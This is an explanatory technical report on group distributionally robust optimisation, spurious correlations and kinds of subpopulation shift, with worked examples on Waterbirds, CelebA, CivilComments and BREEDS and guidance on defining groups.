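# Group distributionally robust optimisation and worst-case subpopulation shift

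## Groups, average loss and worst-case loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to do tolerably well on each of several groups within its data, as well as on the data as a whole. The developer first sorts the examples into these groups, and training then concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error. Researchers developed the method to address a failure in which a model has an excellent average score but is consistently wrong on one uncommon kind of example.

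Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, shows the failure plainly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (one of two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, or 4,795 pictures in total.

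A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, or 95.0%. It gets all 56 waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water wrong, which someone who looked only at the average accuracy would miss.

A *loss* measures how bad a prediction is on one example. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), searches for the model with the smallest average loss over the training examples.

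A *subpopulation* is any part of the population, whether or not anyone has identified it. A *group* is a subpopulation that someone defined before training, usually by combining the label with an attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of label (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). A picture's *group label* records which group it belongs to. Group DRO requires group labels during training, but the trained model uses only the picture.

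When every example belongs to exactly one group, the average loss is a weighted sum over the groups:

average loss = Σ (group's share of the data) × (average loss within the group)

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the examples, so a model that misclassifies all of them loses only 1.2 points of average accuracy. A drop that small is easy to miss because models' scores also differ slightly for other reasons.

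The link between background and bird is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold in use. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway behind the car, and point out that nothing in ordinary training prevents this. The average does favour a model that recognises birds, since it could score 100% where the background rule scores 95%. But the gap is small, and a large network can also close it by memorising the 240 exceptions, which doesn't help with new pictures.

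A model's *worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. For the pure background rule, this is zero. Real networks do better but show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test pictures, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

### Choosing a model against an adversary

ERM assumes that the examples a model is used on will resemble the training examples and occur in the same proportions. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops this assumption. The designer instead chooses a set of distributions, each specifying how often each kind of example occurs. This *uncertainty set* is meant to include any distribution that may arise in use. Training then minimises the model's loss under whichever distribution in the set makes it highest.

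This problem can be described as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses a model, and the adversary, who knows the model, picks the distribution in the uncertainty set on which it does worst. The learner therefore tries to make this worst-case loss as small as possible. The adversary represents the maximisation inside the minimisation, and the method does not assume that anyone is actually choosing distributions to harm the model. If the distribution met in use is in the uncertainty set, the model's expected loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case loss. This guarantee does not cover distributions outside the set.

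Suppose the learner must choose between the background rule and a bird model that ignores the background and misclassifies one picture in ten in each of the four groups. If loss is measured by the error rate, ERM selects the background rule, which has an average error of 5%, compared with 10% for the bird model. An adversary who can mix the four groups in any proportions can raise the background rule's error to 100% by choosing only waterbirds on land, while the bird model's error stays at 10% for every mixture. To minimise the worst-case error, the learner should choose the bird model, even though its average error is five points higher on data like the training set.

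The result therefore depends on what the adversary is allowed to choose, and the obvious way to limit its choices worked poorly for this purpose.

### Why the groups need names

Researchers in robust optimisation had defined an uncertainty set before anyone applied the method to spurious correlations in neural networks. Their set contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution, as measured by an *f-divergence*. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, trace this approach to Bagnell (2005) and Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013). An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of each possible example's new probability to its old one, then averages the results under the old distribution. In practice, the adversary gives each training example its own weight. The weights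 must average 1, and the limit on the divergence keeps them from becoming too uneven.

This approach doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which examples will matter, but it can never rank the bird model above the background rule. If no picture may count more than double, the adversary doubles the weight of each classifier's mistakes, which raises the background rule's error from 5% to 10% and the bird model's from 10% to 20%. If pictures may count triple, the errors are 15% and 30%. Whatever the limit, the background rule has the lower error unless both classifiers reach 100%.

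Hu and colleagues proved in general that, under the 0-1 loss, the model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower adversarial error, as long as the adversarial error stays below 100%. This holds because every mistake has the same loss, so in the example the adversary gains no more from a waterbird on land than from any other misclassified picture. The adversarial error therefore depends only on how many mistakes there are, and it makes no difference that all the background rule's mistakes are on birds in the wrong place.

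The paper also covers training with a smooth loss, under which mistakes differ in size. With unlimited data and a model able to represent any function, adversarial training can end at the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, which is also the target of ordinary training. The paper acknowledges that this result rests on strong assumptions. A further theorem covers models of limited flexibility with a single numerical output, trained on finite data. For these, any stationary point of adversarial training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. A designer who wants robustness to a changed population therefore gets roughly ERM with extra sensitivity to outliers. These theorems apply to classification. In regression, where the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, the same procedure may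 give real robustness, though it remains sensitive to outliers.

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) wanted a language model that would predict restaurant reviews well after training on a mixture made up mostly of news. An adversary that can choose any sentences picks the hardest and strangest ones in the corpus, including ungrammatical ones, rather than reviews. The model then has to assign probability to text that no realistic use would contain. With this unrestricted adversary, perplexity on reviews (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose above 80, compared with 43 for ordinary training on a mixture with only 10% reviews.

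Researchers call an uncertainty set too pessimistic when its worst case is a population that nobody expects to meet, and guarding against that population makes the model perform worse on more likely ones.

Hu and colleagues proposed that the user divide the training data into groups and that all the examples in a group, such as waterbirds on land, carry the same weight. On Waterbirds the adversary would then set four weights, which must average to 1, leaving three free numbers instead of 4,794. The proofs of pessimism no longer apply, because they depended on the adversary being able to weight each example separately. However, a person has to supply the groups, and that choice reflects an assumption about how future data may differ from the training data.

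This reduced worst-case error in their experiments. On a letter-recognition dataset with the class labels as groups, estimated worst-case error was 36.6% under ERM, 34.7% with the unrestricted adversary and 22.5% with the grouped version. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% under ERM to 19.3% with groups. "Worst-case" here meant the worst reweighting of those same groups, so the grouped method was tested on the objective it was trained for, and the models were linear. The results confirm that the method does what it was designed to do, but show little more than that.

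The paper appeared at a conference in 2018, and two extensions followed within about a year. Oren and colleagues applied the idea to language models and let the adversary shift weight among topics, which were found by a clustering algorithm rather than named by a person. Sagawa and colleagues applied the method to large image and text classifiers, in the form that later work usually calls group DRO. They used prior knowledge of a spurious correlation to define the groups, and they removed the limit on how far the group weights could move. Hu and colleagues had kept the weights within a fixed divergence of the training proportions. Without that limit, the worst mixture is always a single group, so the method minimises the largest average loss among the groups. The uncertainty set then includes distributions far from the training data, such as one made up entirely of waterbirds on land, but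 only those that are mixtures of the defined groups. Sagawa and colleagues also found that this objective is not enough by itself for networks that can fit their training data perfectly, and that it must be combined with unusually strong measures against overfitting.

### The standard datasets

Much of the evidence on group DRO comes from four datasets. Sagawa and colleagues used three of them. The fourth is CivilComments, for which this report uses the version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models under distribution shift.

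| Dataset | What the model predicts | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word present or not | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |
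| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of any of eight identities | 269,038 | toxic comments mentioning "other religions" (520 in the test set) |

Although Waterbirds and CelebA look alike in the table, the attribute alone is almost enough to predict the label in Waterbirds but not in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. *Mind the GAP* counts 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are therefore blond. A rule based only on gender could do no better than answer "not blond" every time, which is right for 85% of the pictures. But because blond hair is less common among men, a model that uses gender as one cue among others will tend to miss blond men.

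MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who produced the data used negation more often when writing contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues mark a pair as containing negation if "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" occurs in the hypothesis, which gives six groups with the three labels. From the group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), only about 7% of training pairs contain one of these words. Of those, 76% are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without one. The shortcut is a good guide where it applies, but it seldom applies, and a model that relied on nothing else would do badly even on average. (The same paper has slightly different totals for Waterbirds, with twelve pictures fewer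 in one of the two large groups and twelve more in the other. The two small groups are the same.)

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds pictures themselves, so they could balance the validation and test sets by placing each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, over ten times as many as the training set, which makes accuracy on that group much easier to estimate. Balancing also changes the average accuracy, and the background rule would score 50% on the raw test set. They therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives an average for data like the training data and returns the rule's score to 95%. Practitioners would normally have to split a validation set from the same skewed data, with only a handful of the rare birds in it. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning a model for its worst group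 would then be harder and noisier.

CivilComments fits the scheme least well. It contains comments on online articles, each rated for toxicity by at least ten crowdworkers. A classifier may learn to treat the mere mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. The groups are therefore based on whether a comment mentions each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), regardless of who wrote it. Crossing these identities with the toxicity label gives 16 groups. *WILDS* includes the label because accuracy could be equal for two identities even if most mistakes on one were harmless comments flagged as toxic and most mistakes on the other were toxic comments let through.

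These 16 groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and many comments mention none, so they belong to no group. The weighted sum given earlier does not hold for these groups because it assumes that every example belongs to exactly one group. Researchers still use the dataset, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses the overlapping groups alongside Waterbirds and CelebA.

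## Which kind of shift to expect between training and use

Group DRO limits the loss on any population that mixes the predefined groups in new proportions. Populations also change in other ways, and the loss can then exceed the largest group loss. Before choosing groups, a developer therefore needs some idea of how the population the model will be used on will differ from the training data.

Let a_g be group g's share of the training data, and let P_g be the distribution of the examples inside that group. If every example belongs to exactly one group, then

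training distribution = Σ a_g P_g

In a *proportion shift*, the groups have new shares b_g in use, and nothing changes inside any of them:

distribution in use = Σ b_g P_g

In a *within-group shift*, the contents of at least one group change from P_g to some other distribution Q_g, whether or not the shares change too:

distribution in use = Σ b_g Q_g

In an *unseen-group shift*, a subpopulation that was absent from training, with distribution R, makes up a fraction c of the population in use. The shares b_g then add up to 1 − c:

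distribution in use = Σ b_g P_g + c R

These changes can happen together. *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (2024) deals with a new category that appears while the proportions of the old ones are changing. A common way to find the new category assumes that data from the old categories are still distributed as they were before. That assumption fails if, say, kitchen products have become rarer relative to sports products.

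### The same model under each shift

Suppose a classifier has an error of 3% on group A and 30% on group B, and the training data are 95% A and 5% B. Its average error is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.35%. If the two groups are equally common in use, the error is 16.5%. If every example comes from B, the error is 30%, which is the highest possible for any mixture of A and B.

Each percentage point of the population that moves from A to B adds 0.27 points to the average error, because the two groups' errors are 27 points apart. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the general rule that the effect depends on how much the proportions change, how far apart the groups' losses are, and whether the shift favours the groups with higher losses. A large shift between two groups with similar errors barely changes the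 average error, and a shift towards A would lower it.

This calculation assumes that the errors inside A and B stay at 3% and 30%. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states the underlying assumption as an equation, in which each group's features and labels have the same joint distribution in training and in use. Waterbirds nearly meets this assumption because its training and test pictures differ mainly in how often each combination of bird and background occurs, but we can seldom be sure that it holds for real populations.

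Now suppose B consists of two equal halves with errors of 50% and 10%, for an average of 30%. If the first half grows to 90% of B, B's error rises to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. A population drawn entirely from B would then exceed the supposed worst case of 30%. The adversary in group DRO cannot produce this population because it sets a single weight for the whole of B. The overall average may not reveal the change either, since it rises only from 4.35% to 5.15% if A still makes up 95% of the population.

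If the developer had made the two halves separate groups, this would have been a proportion shift, with a ceiling of 50%. So the kind of shift depends on how the developer drew the groups as well as on what changed in the world. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses a case of this, in which an outcome becomes more or less frequent within a demographic group while people with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose 10% of a group's patients have a disease, and a model misses 40% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Its error on the group is 8.5%. If the disease spreads to 30% of the group, the error rises to 15.5%. This is a within-group shift if the developer grouped patients by demographic attribute alone. If the groups combine the attribute with the label, it is a proportion shift, and the error cannot exceed 40%, the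 rate for sick patients.

Finer groups help only if the training data contain the kind of example that becomes more common in use. Suppose a group C appears in use but had no examples in training. Its error could be anything from 0% to 100%, and its log loss has no upper limit. The developer can bound the overall error only by limiting C's share. If C is 10% of the population and the rest is still 95% A and 5% B, the overall error is between 3.9% and 13.9%.

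### What authors mean by "subpopulation shift"

Papers with "subpopulation shift" in their titles may be about different problems. *WILDS* uses the term when every group in the test data also occurs in training and only the proportions differ. If the training and test groups are disjoint, as when a tumour detector trains on slides from some hospitals and is used at another, *WILDS* calls the problem "domain generalisation". Five of its ten datasets involve only domain generalisation, four combine the two problems, and one, CivilComments, involves only subpopulation shift.

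In FMoW, one of the combined datasets, a model classifies land use from satellite images. It trains on images from before a certain year and is tested on later images from the same regions. If a developer groups the images by region, the change over time is a within-group shift, which *WILDS* does not name separately. *WILDS* also acknowledges that its two categories can be hard to tell apart, since a test group may appear in training, but very rarely.

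*Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also use "subpopulation shift" to mean a change in subpopulation proportions. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) use the term for test subpopulations that are absent from training. They mention in a footnote that their method could also create milder shifts, in which the training and test data contain the same subpopulations at different frequencies. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) makes the lack of overlap part of the definition.

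Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, first describe a shift in proportions, where a "vehicle" class goes from half cars and half motorcycles to 10% cars and 90% motorcycles, then add that models will also encounter unseen subpopulations. Their formal definition covers both. It pairs each part of the training distribution (the source) with a part of the distribution in use (the target) that has the same label. The paired parts may have different contents, but the target part's share can be at most r times the source part's. One of their examples contrasts poodles eating dog food with Labradors eating meat.

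Cai and colleagues can still limit the error on such a target, but they need unlabelled examples from it and an assumption that connects each pair. Small alterations to a picture, such as cropping it, must link the pictures within a pair closely enough that any set of up to half the pair has a neighbourhood at least c times its size, with c above 1 (or covers the whole pair). Training starts from a classifier that is right more often than it gives any particular wrong answer, by a margin γ, on every source part. It then looks for a model that agrees with this classifier on the source and whose predictions seldom change under small alterations. The error on the target is at most

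max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

where μ is an upper limit on how often a small alteration would change the true label. With c = 2, r = 2, μ = 0.001 and γ = 0.5, this comes to 9.6%. The assumptions are hard to check on real photographs, but in an experiment on a BREEDS task, training of this type did over 8% better than methods that try to make source and target data look alike to the network.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes subpopulation shift as a change in proportions and writes both distributions as mixtures of the same groups. It still counts attributes that never occur in training as one type of subpopulation shift. The formula permits this because an unseen group has a training share a_g of zero. But nobody can estimate a model's loss on a group without examples from it, so group DRO has to leave that group out of the maximum it minimises.

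### How BREEDS tests unseen subpopulations

Santurkar and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, to test whether models can classify subpopulations missing from their training data. They merged similar classes into superclasses for the model to predict, and used the original classes as subpopulations. For example, a model that has seen only poodles and terriers labelled "dog" can be tested on whether it recognises a Dalmatian as a dog.

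ImageNet's classes are part of WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings, but words with related meanings don't always name things that look alike. For example, WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Its dog branch is also 25 times the size of its cat branch, and some entries have more than one parent. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand, grouping classes by appearance and placing equally specific ones at the same level.

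"BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift" creates each task by choosing a level of a class hierarchy and drawing the same number of classes at random for each superclass. It then randomly assigns half of these classes to the source and half to the target. The model trains on the source, and its accuracy on the target shows how well it generalises to unseen subpopulations. In the Living-17 task, the training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the target dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. The training bears are sloth bears and American black bears, and the target bears are polar bears and brown bears. Since all the pictures come from one dataset, differences in how people collected them should have little effect on the result.

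The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, after ordinary training.

| Task | Superclasses | Classes in each | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

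Accuracy falls by between 29 and 46 percentage points. Retraining only the network's last layer on labelled target pictures recovers between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy, so the earlier layers had already learned much of what the model needed. The recovery figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the learning rate for retraining by its test accuracy. Retraining also requires labelled pictures of the new subpopulations, so they are no longer unseen.

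The size of the drop depends on how much the unseen classes differ from the training classes. Santurkar and colleagues found that models did much better on the target when closely related classes were on opposite sides of the split than when the two sides were far apart in the hierarchy. Source accuracy was about the same in both cases. The figures in the table therefore do not predict the drop for other unseen groups.

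People handled the shift much better than the networks did. Crowdworkers saw source pictures from two unnamed superclasses and sorted target pictures between them only slightly less accurately than they sorted further source pictures. On the same two-way tasks, the best network was more accurate than the crowdworkers on source pictures but less accurate on target pictures. The comparison somewhat favours people. Hiding the names kept the crowdworkers from simply looking for dogs, but most of them had probably seen many breeds before, whereas the network had seen only the source classes.

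Santurkar and colleagues also tried several techniques for making networks less sensitive to altered images, including adversarial training (training on images with small changes chosen to cause errors) and erasing random patches. None raised the fraction of source accuracy retained on the target by more than a few percentage points. They did not test group DRO, which could not have given the target classes any weight in any case.

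A model's confidence may also give little warning that an input comes from an unseen subpopulation. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, compared accuracy with confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. On their version of Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on seen classes to 56.8% on unseen ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. Blurring or otherwise corrupting the images until accuracy dropped by the same amount reduced confidence about twice as much.

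Su and colleagues then tested whether low confidence could identify pictures from unseen classes. With the threshold set to flag 5% of pictures from seen classes, this method flagged 12–16% of those from unseen classes on the three larger sets of ImageNet pictures, and 6% on iNaturalist, a dataset of species photographs. Accuracy also fell less on iNaturalist, where the training data covered thousands of species, dropping by 7 to 13 points. These results are for image networks trained from scratch. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet made unseen classes easier to detect and reduced the overconfidence without removing it.

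### Yang and colleagues' four types

BREEDS isolates one kind of change, whereas most datasets contain several imbalances at once. Yang and colleagues separate these by splitting an input x into core features, which really do indicate the label y, and an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself and should stay the same in use. The second shows how far the attribute favours a label once the core features are known, and the last is how common the label is. Each type of shift is an imbalance in the second or last factor that exists in training but not in use:

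| Type | In the training data | In use | Datasets marked with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | an attribute is much more common with one label than overall | it is as common with that label as overall | Waterbirds, CelebA |
| Attribute imbalance | for a given label, one attribute is much more common than another | both are equally common | Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CivilComments |
| Class imbalance | one label is much more common than another | both are equally common | Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments |
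| Attribute generalisation | an attribute never occurs | it occurs | Living-17 |

(The definitions for attributes compare examples with the same core features.)

Waterbirds has a spurious correlation between background and class, because water is behind 95% of the waterbirds but only 26% of all the birds. It also has attribute imbalance, with land behind 74% of the birds, and class imbalance, with landbirds making up 77%. Yang and colleagues mark MultiNLI only for attribute imbalance, even though its negation words are correlated with contradictions, so a dataset they don't mark for spurious correlation may still have one.

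If the core features completely determine the label, the second factor equals 1 for the correct label, and the background adds no information. A trained network may still rely on the background, but the formula cannot explain why, because it describes the probabilities in the data, not how a network learns.

If each group is a combination of label and attribute, then spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance are all proportion shifts, and attribute generalisation is an unseen-group shift. None of the four is a within-group shift, because the framework keeps each group's contents fixed. The type of shift matters when choosing a method, because in Yang and colleagues' benchmark existing algorithms helped with some of the four types and not others.

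### Questions for identifying the shift

The developer needs to know whether the training data include every kind of example the model will meet, with enough of each to measure the model's error. Lists of hospitals, devices, years, regions and product types are a better guide to this than the model's confidence. If a kind is missing, the shift includes an unseen group, and the developer needs data from that group. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) present a method that lets the evaluator choose which variables may change, but they warn that a single dataset cannot show how a model performs in situations missing from that dataset. Their example is data from an emergency department, where some events that happen in an intensive care unit cannot occur.

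For a group that occurs in both training and use, a clear difference between the error on held-out training examples and the error on recent labelled examples indicates a within-group shift, but in small samples such a difference can arise by chance. If group B's true error is still 30%, the error measured on 100 recent examples has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a measured error of 46% would be strong evidence of a change. With 20 examples, the standard error is about 10 points, and the same result could be chance.

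Have the groups' shares changed, and are the groups with higher errors growing? If this is the only change, group DRO is designed for it. If shares and contents have both changed, a developer can separate the two effects. Let e_g be the old error in each group and e'_g the new one. Without unseen groups,

change in average error = Σ (b_g − a_g) e_g + Σ b_g (e'_g − e_g)

Suppose A and B are now equally common and B's error has risen to 46%. The average error rises from 4.35% to 24.5%, an increase of 20.15 points. The new proportions account for 12.15 of these points and the change within B for the other 8. If a group C that was absent from training also appears, it contributes its share of the data times its error to the average.

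A shift may harm a subpopulation that nobody has named. Comparing the predefined groups will not reveal a drop in performance that affects only part of one of them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes statistical tests to check whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered a disproportionate loss of performance between two datasets, and which variables might explain it.

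Retraining a model on examples from the new population can show how much of a drop in accuracy the shift caused. *WILDS* gives the example of a model trained to detect heads of wheat in European fields and then used on North American ones. Its accuracy may be lower because the fields look different, or because densely packed wheat is harder to count anywhere. To tell these apart, a developer can replace some of the training examples with examples from the new population, retrain, and test both models on the same new data. If the retrained model does much better, the shift caused at least that much of the drop. If it does no better, the new examples may be harder.

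## Choosing the groups

Group DRO protects only against new mixtures of the groups it is given, so its value depends on how the developer defines them. The developer has to decide which attributes to use, whether to combine them with the label, how finely to divide the data, and whether one example may belong to several groups.

### Which attributes to use

Training data alone cannot show which attributes matter. Suppose every waterbird in a dataset were on water and every landbird on land. The bird and the background would predict the label equally well, and nothing in the pictures would show which of them will still predict it when the model is used. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a general result by Lin and colleagues (2022), in which two causal models have the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. The developer therefore needs outside knowledge, such as how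 people collected the data.

Developers often define groups by whatever attributes the dataset records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures in medical imaging don't always follow the available metadata. Some causes aren't recorded at all, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives the example of properties of the image signal that are missing from clinical logs.

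When a model's error differs between two recorded groups, the attribute that separates them may not be the cause. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex didn't help, nor did altering the sex-specific regions of the X-rays. Researchers later found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires were more common in one sex's X-rays, and that the model was using them as signs of disease. Once the test data were balanced for these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

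One precaution is to check whether an attribute still predicts errors after adjusting for the others. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* did this for mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. This check only covers recorded attributes, so it could not have found the chest drains unless someone had labelled them.

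### Combining attributes with the label

Knowing the right attribute is not always enough. On Waterbirds the developer knows that the background is the problem, but the background rule still looks acceptable if the groups use background alone:

| Groups | Training error of the background rule in each group | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | waterbirds 5.0%, landbirds 5.0% | 95.0% |
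| Background only | land 1.6%, water 14.8% | 85.2% |
| Label and background | 0% for both matching groups, 100% for both others | 0% |

The background rule misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land, but grouping by background alone pools them with 3,498 landbirds, so the rule's error on the land group is only 1.6%. An adversary that can reweight only the two background groups can raise the rule's error to at most 14.8%, by putting all the weight on the water group. Group DRO would therefore select the earlier bird model, which misclassified 10% of every group, over the background rule, but would not select a bird model that misclassified 15%. With all four groups, it would select either bird model, because the background rule's error on waterbirds on land would count as a worst-group error of 100%.

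Alloula and colleagues tested many such groupings on data with a binary label and two binary attributes, A and S. In training, A agrees with the label in 87.5% of examples (95% when S is 0 and 80% when S is 1), so a model can use it as a shortcut. In the test data, A agrees with the label only half the time. The set-up imitates the chest X-ray case, with A standing for the chest drains and S for sex. The researchers built four datasets of this form, from handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and CivilComments.

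The next table gives the lower of the two S groups' test accuracies, averaged over the four datasets. The figures for the groupings are also averaged over two methods, group DRO and resampling, the latter of which draws equally often from every group.

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy of the two S groups |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% |
| S | 69.4% |
| S and label | 69.9% |
| A | 69.6% |
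| A and label | 77.9% |
| A, S and label | 79.2% |
| Four random groups | 69.3% |

Grouping by A and label was therefore much better for the worse-off S group than grouping by S. Grouping by S, by A alone or at random gave results about one percentage point below ERM, but the standard deviations between runs were around two points, so these averages don't establish that such groupings do harm. The AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, provides stronger evidence of harm. Grouping by S reduced it in 10 of 16 experiments across four training methods and four datasets. Alloula and colleagues advise against using any of these methods when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the failure.

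The proportions explain most of the pattern. When the groups are based on A alone, the shortcut works for 87.5% of the examples in each group, and therefore in any mixture of the groups. Grouping by both A and label separates the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails, so giving the four groups equal weight reduces that share to 50%.

Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping could bring the training data to the balanced test data. The eight combinations of A, S and label each make up an eighth of the test data. If p is a combination's share of the training data after reweighting, the distance is the average of ln((1/8)/p) over the eight combinations. (The paper's formula has the two distributions in the opposite order, but its figures match the order used here.) The distance is 0.527 before reweighting, and grouping by A, by S, or by S and label cannot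 reduce it. Grouping by A and label reduces it to 0.113, and grouping by all three variables to zero. The 0.113 remains because, with the four groups weighted equally, the shortcut still works for 73% of examples with S = 0 and 36% of those with S = 1.

This distance predicted test performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But to calculate it, a developer must know the shares of all eight combinations in use, which the researchers knew only because they had built the datasets.

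### How finely to divide the data

With unlimited data, finer groups could only strengthen the guarantee, because a limit on the loss that holds for every part of a group also holds for the whole group. But each extra binary attribute doubles the number of groups, so real datasets eventually have too few examples per group.

Five binary attributes and a binary label give 2⁶ = 64 groups. CelebA's 162,770 training pictures average about 2,500 per group, but they are not evenly divided. If each attribute occurred in 10% of pictures, independently of the others and of hair colour, 22 of the 64 groups would have an expected size below 20, and the blond group with all five attributes would probably be empty. Since group DRO minimises the largest group loss, a group of three pictures can determine what the model learns, even though three pictures give a poor estimate of the error on new ones.

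Sagawa and colleagues trained a CelebA model on 64 groups to see whether group DRO needs an exact list of attributes. They replaced gender, the attribute known to cause the problem, with whether the person was wearing lipstick. They also added four attributes they considered irrelevant: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. They then measured accuracy on the original four groups, which combine hair colour with gender.

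Group DRO with inexact groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM. All three models had the same strong penalty on large weights, which hurts ERM here. The best-tuned ERM model in the paper still reached only 47.8%.

Group DRO can therefore tolerate a substitute attribute and some irrelevant ones, at least in this case. But lipstick is a convenient substitute because it is closely related to gender, so nearly all the blond men should be among the blond people without lipstick. The test doesn't show how group DRO would perform with a list that has no good substitute for the attribute that matters. It also changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the 7.8-point loss came from using lipstick and how much from having 64 groups. The paper reports only one figure for this set-up, with no repeated runs.

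Alloula and colleagues separately varied how finely the groups were divided and found little effect. Their main test split each of four groups at random into two, which should change little because random halves of a group contain the same kinds of example. Their test on CivilComments is more informative because it replaced broad categories with narrower real ones, such as mentions of Christianity in place of mentions of any religion. Performance was again about the same. They conclude that finer groups are unlikely to do harm and may help a developer who is unsure which attribute matters. However, these experiments used far fewer than 64 groups, so they don't show what happens when many groups are nearly empty.

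Groups that are too broad can hide differences in performance within them. Movva and colleagues (2023), cited by Alloula and colleagues, found that the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four commonly used ethnic categories than between them.

### Overlapping groups and their intersections

A developer can keep the groups larger by letting them overlap. With five binary attributes and a binary label, pairing each value of each attribute with each label gives 20 groups instead of 64, and every example belongs to five of them. CivilComments uses 16 groups for the same reason, because combining all eight identity mentions with the toxicity label would give 512. Group DRO can still minimise the largest group loss when groups overlap, but a bound on that loss no longer bounds the loss on each intersection of groups.

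Suppose a population has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. A model makes no errors on younger women and older men, but has a 40% error rate on older women and younger men. Its error rate is then 20% for women, men, younger people and older people, so comparing these four groups would reveal no problem. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) called this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They studied rates of positive decisions and false positives, but the same arithmetic applies to overall error rates.

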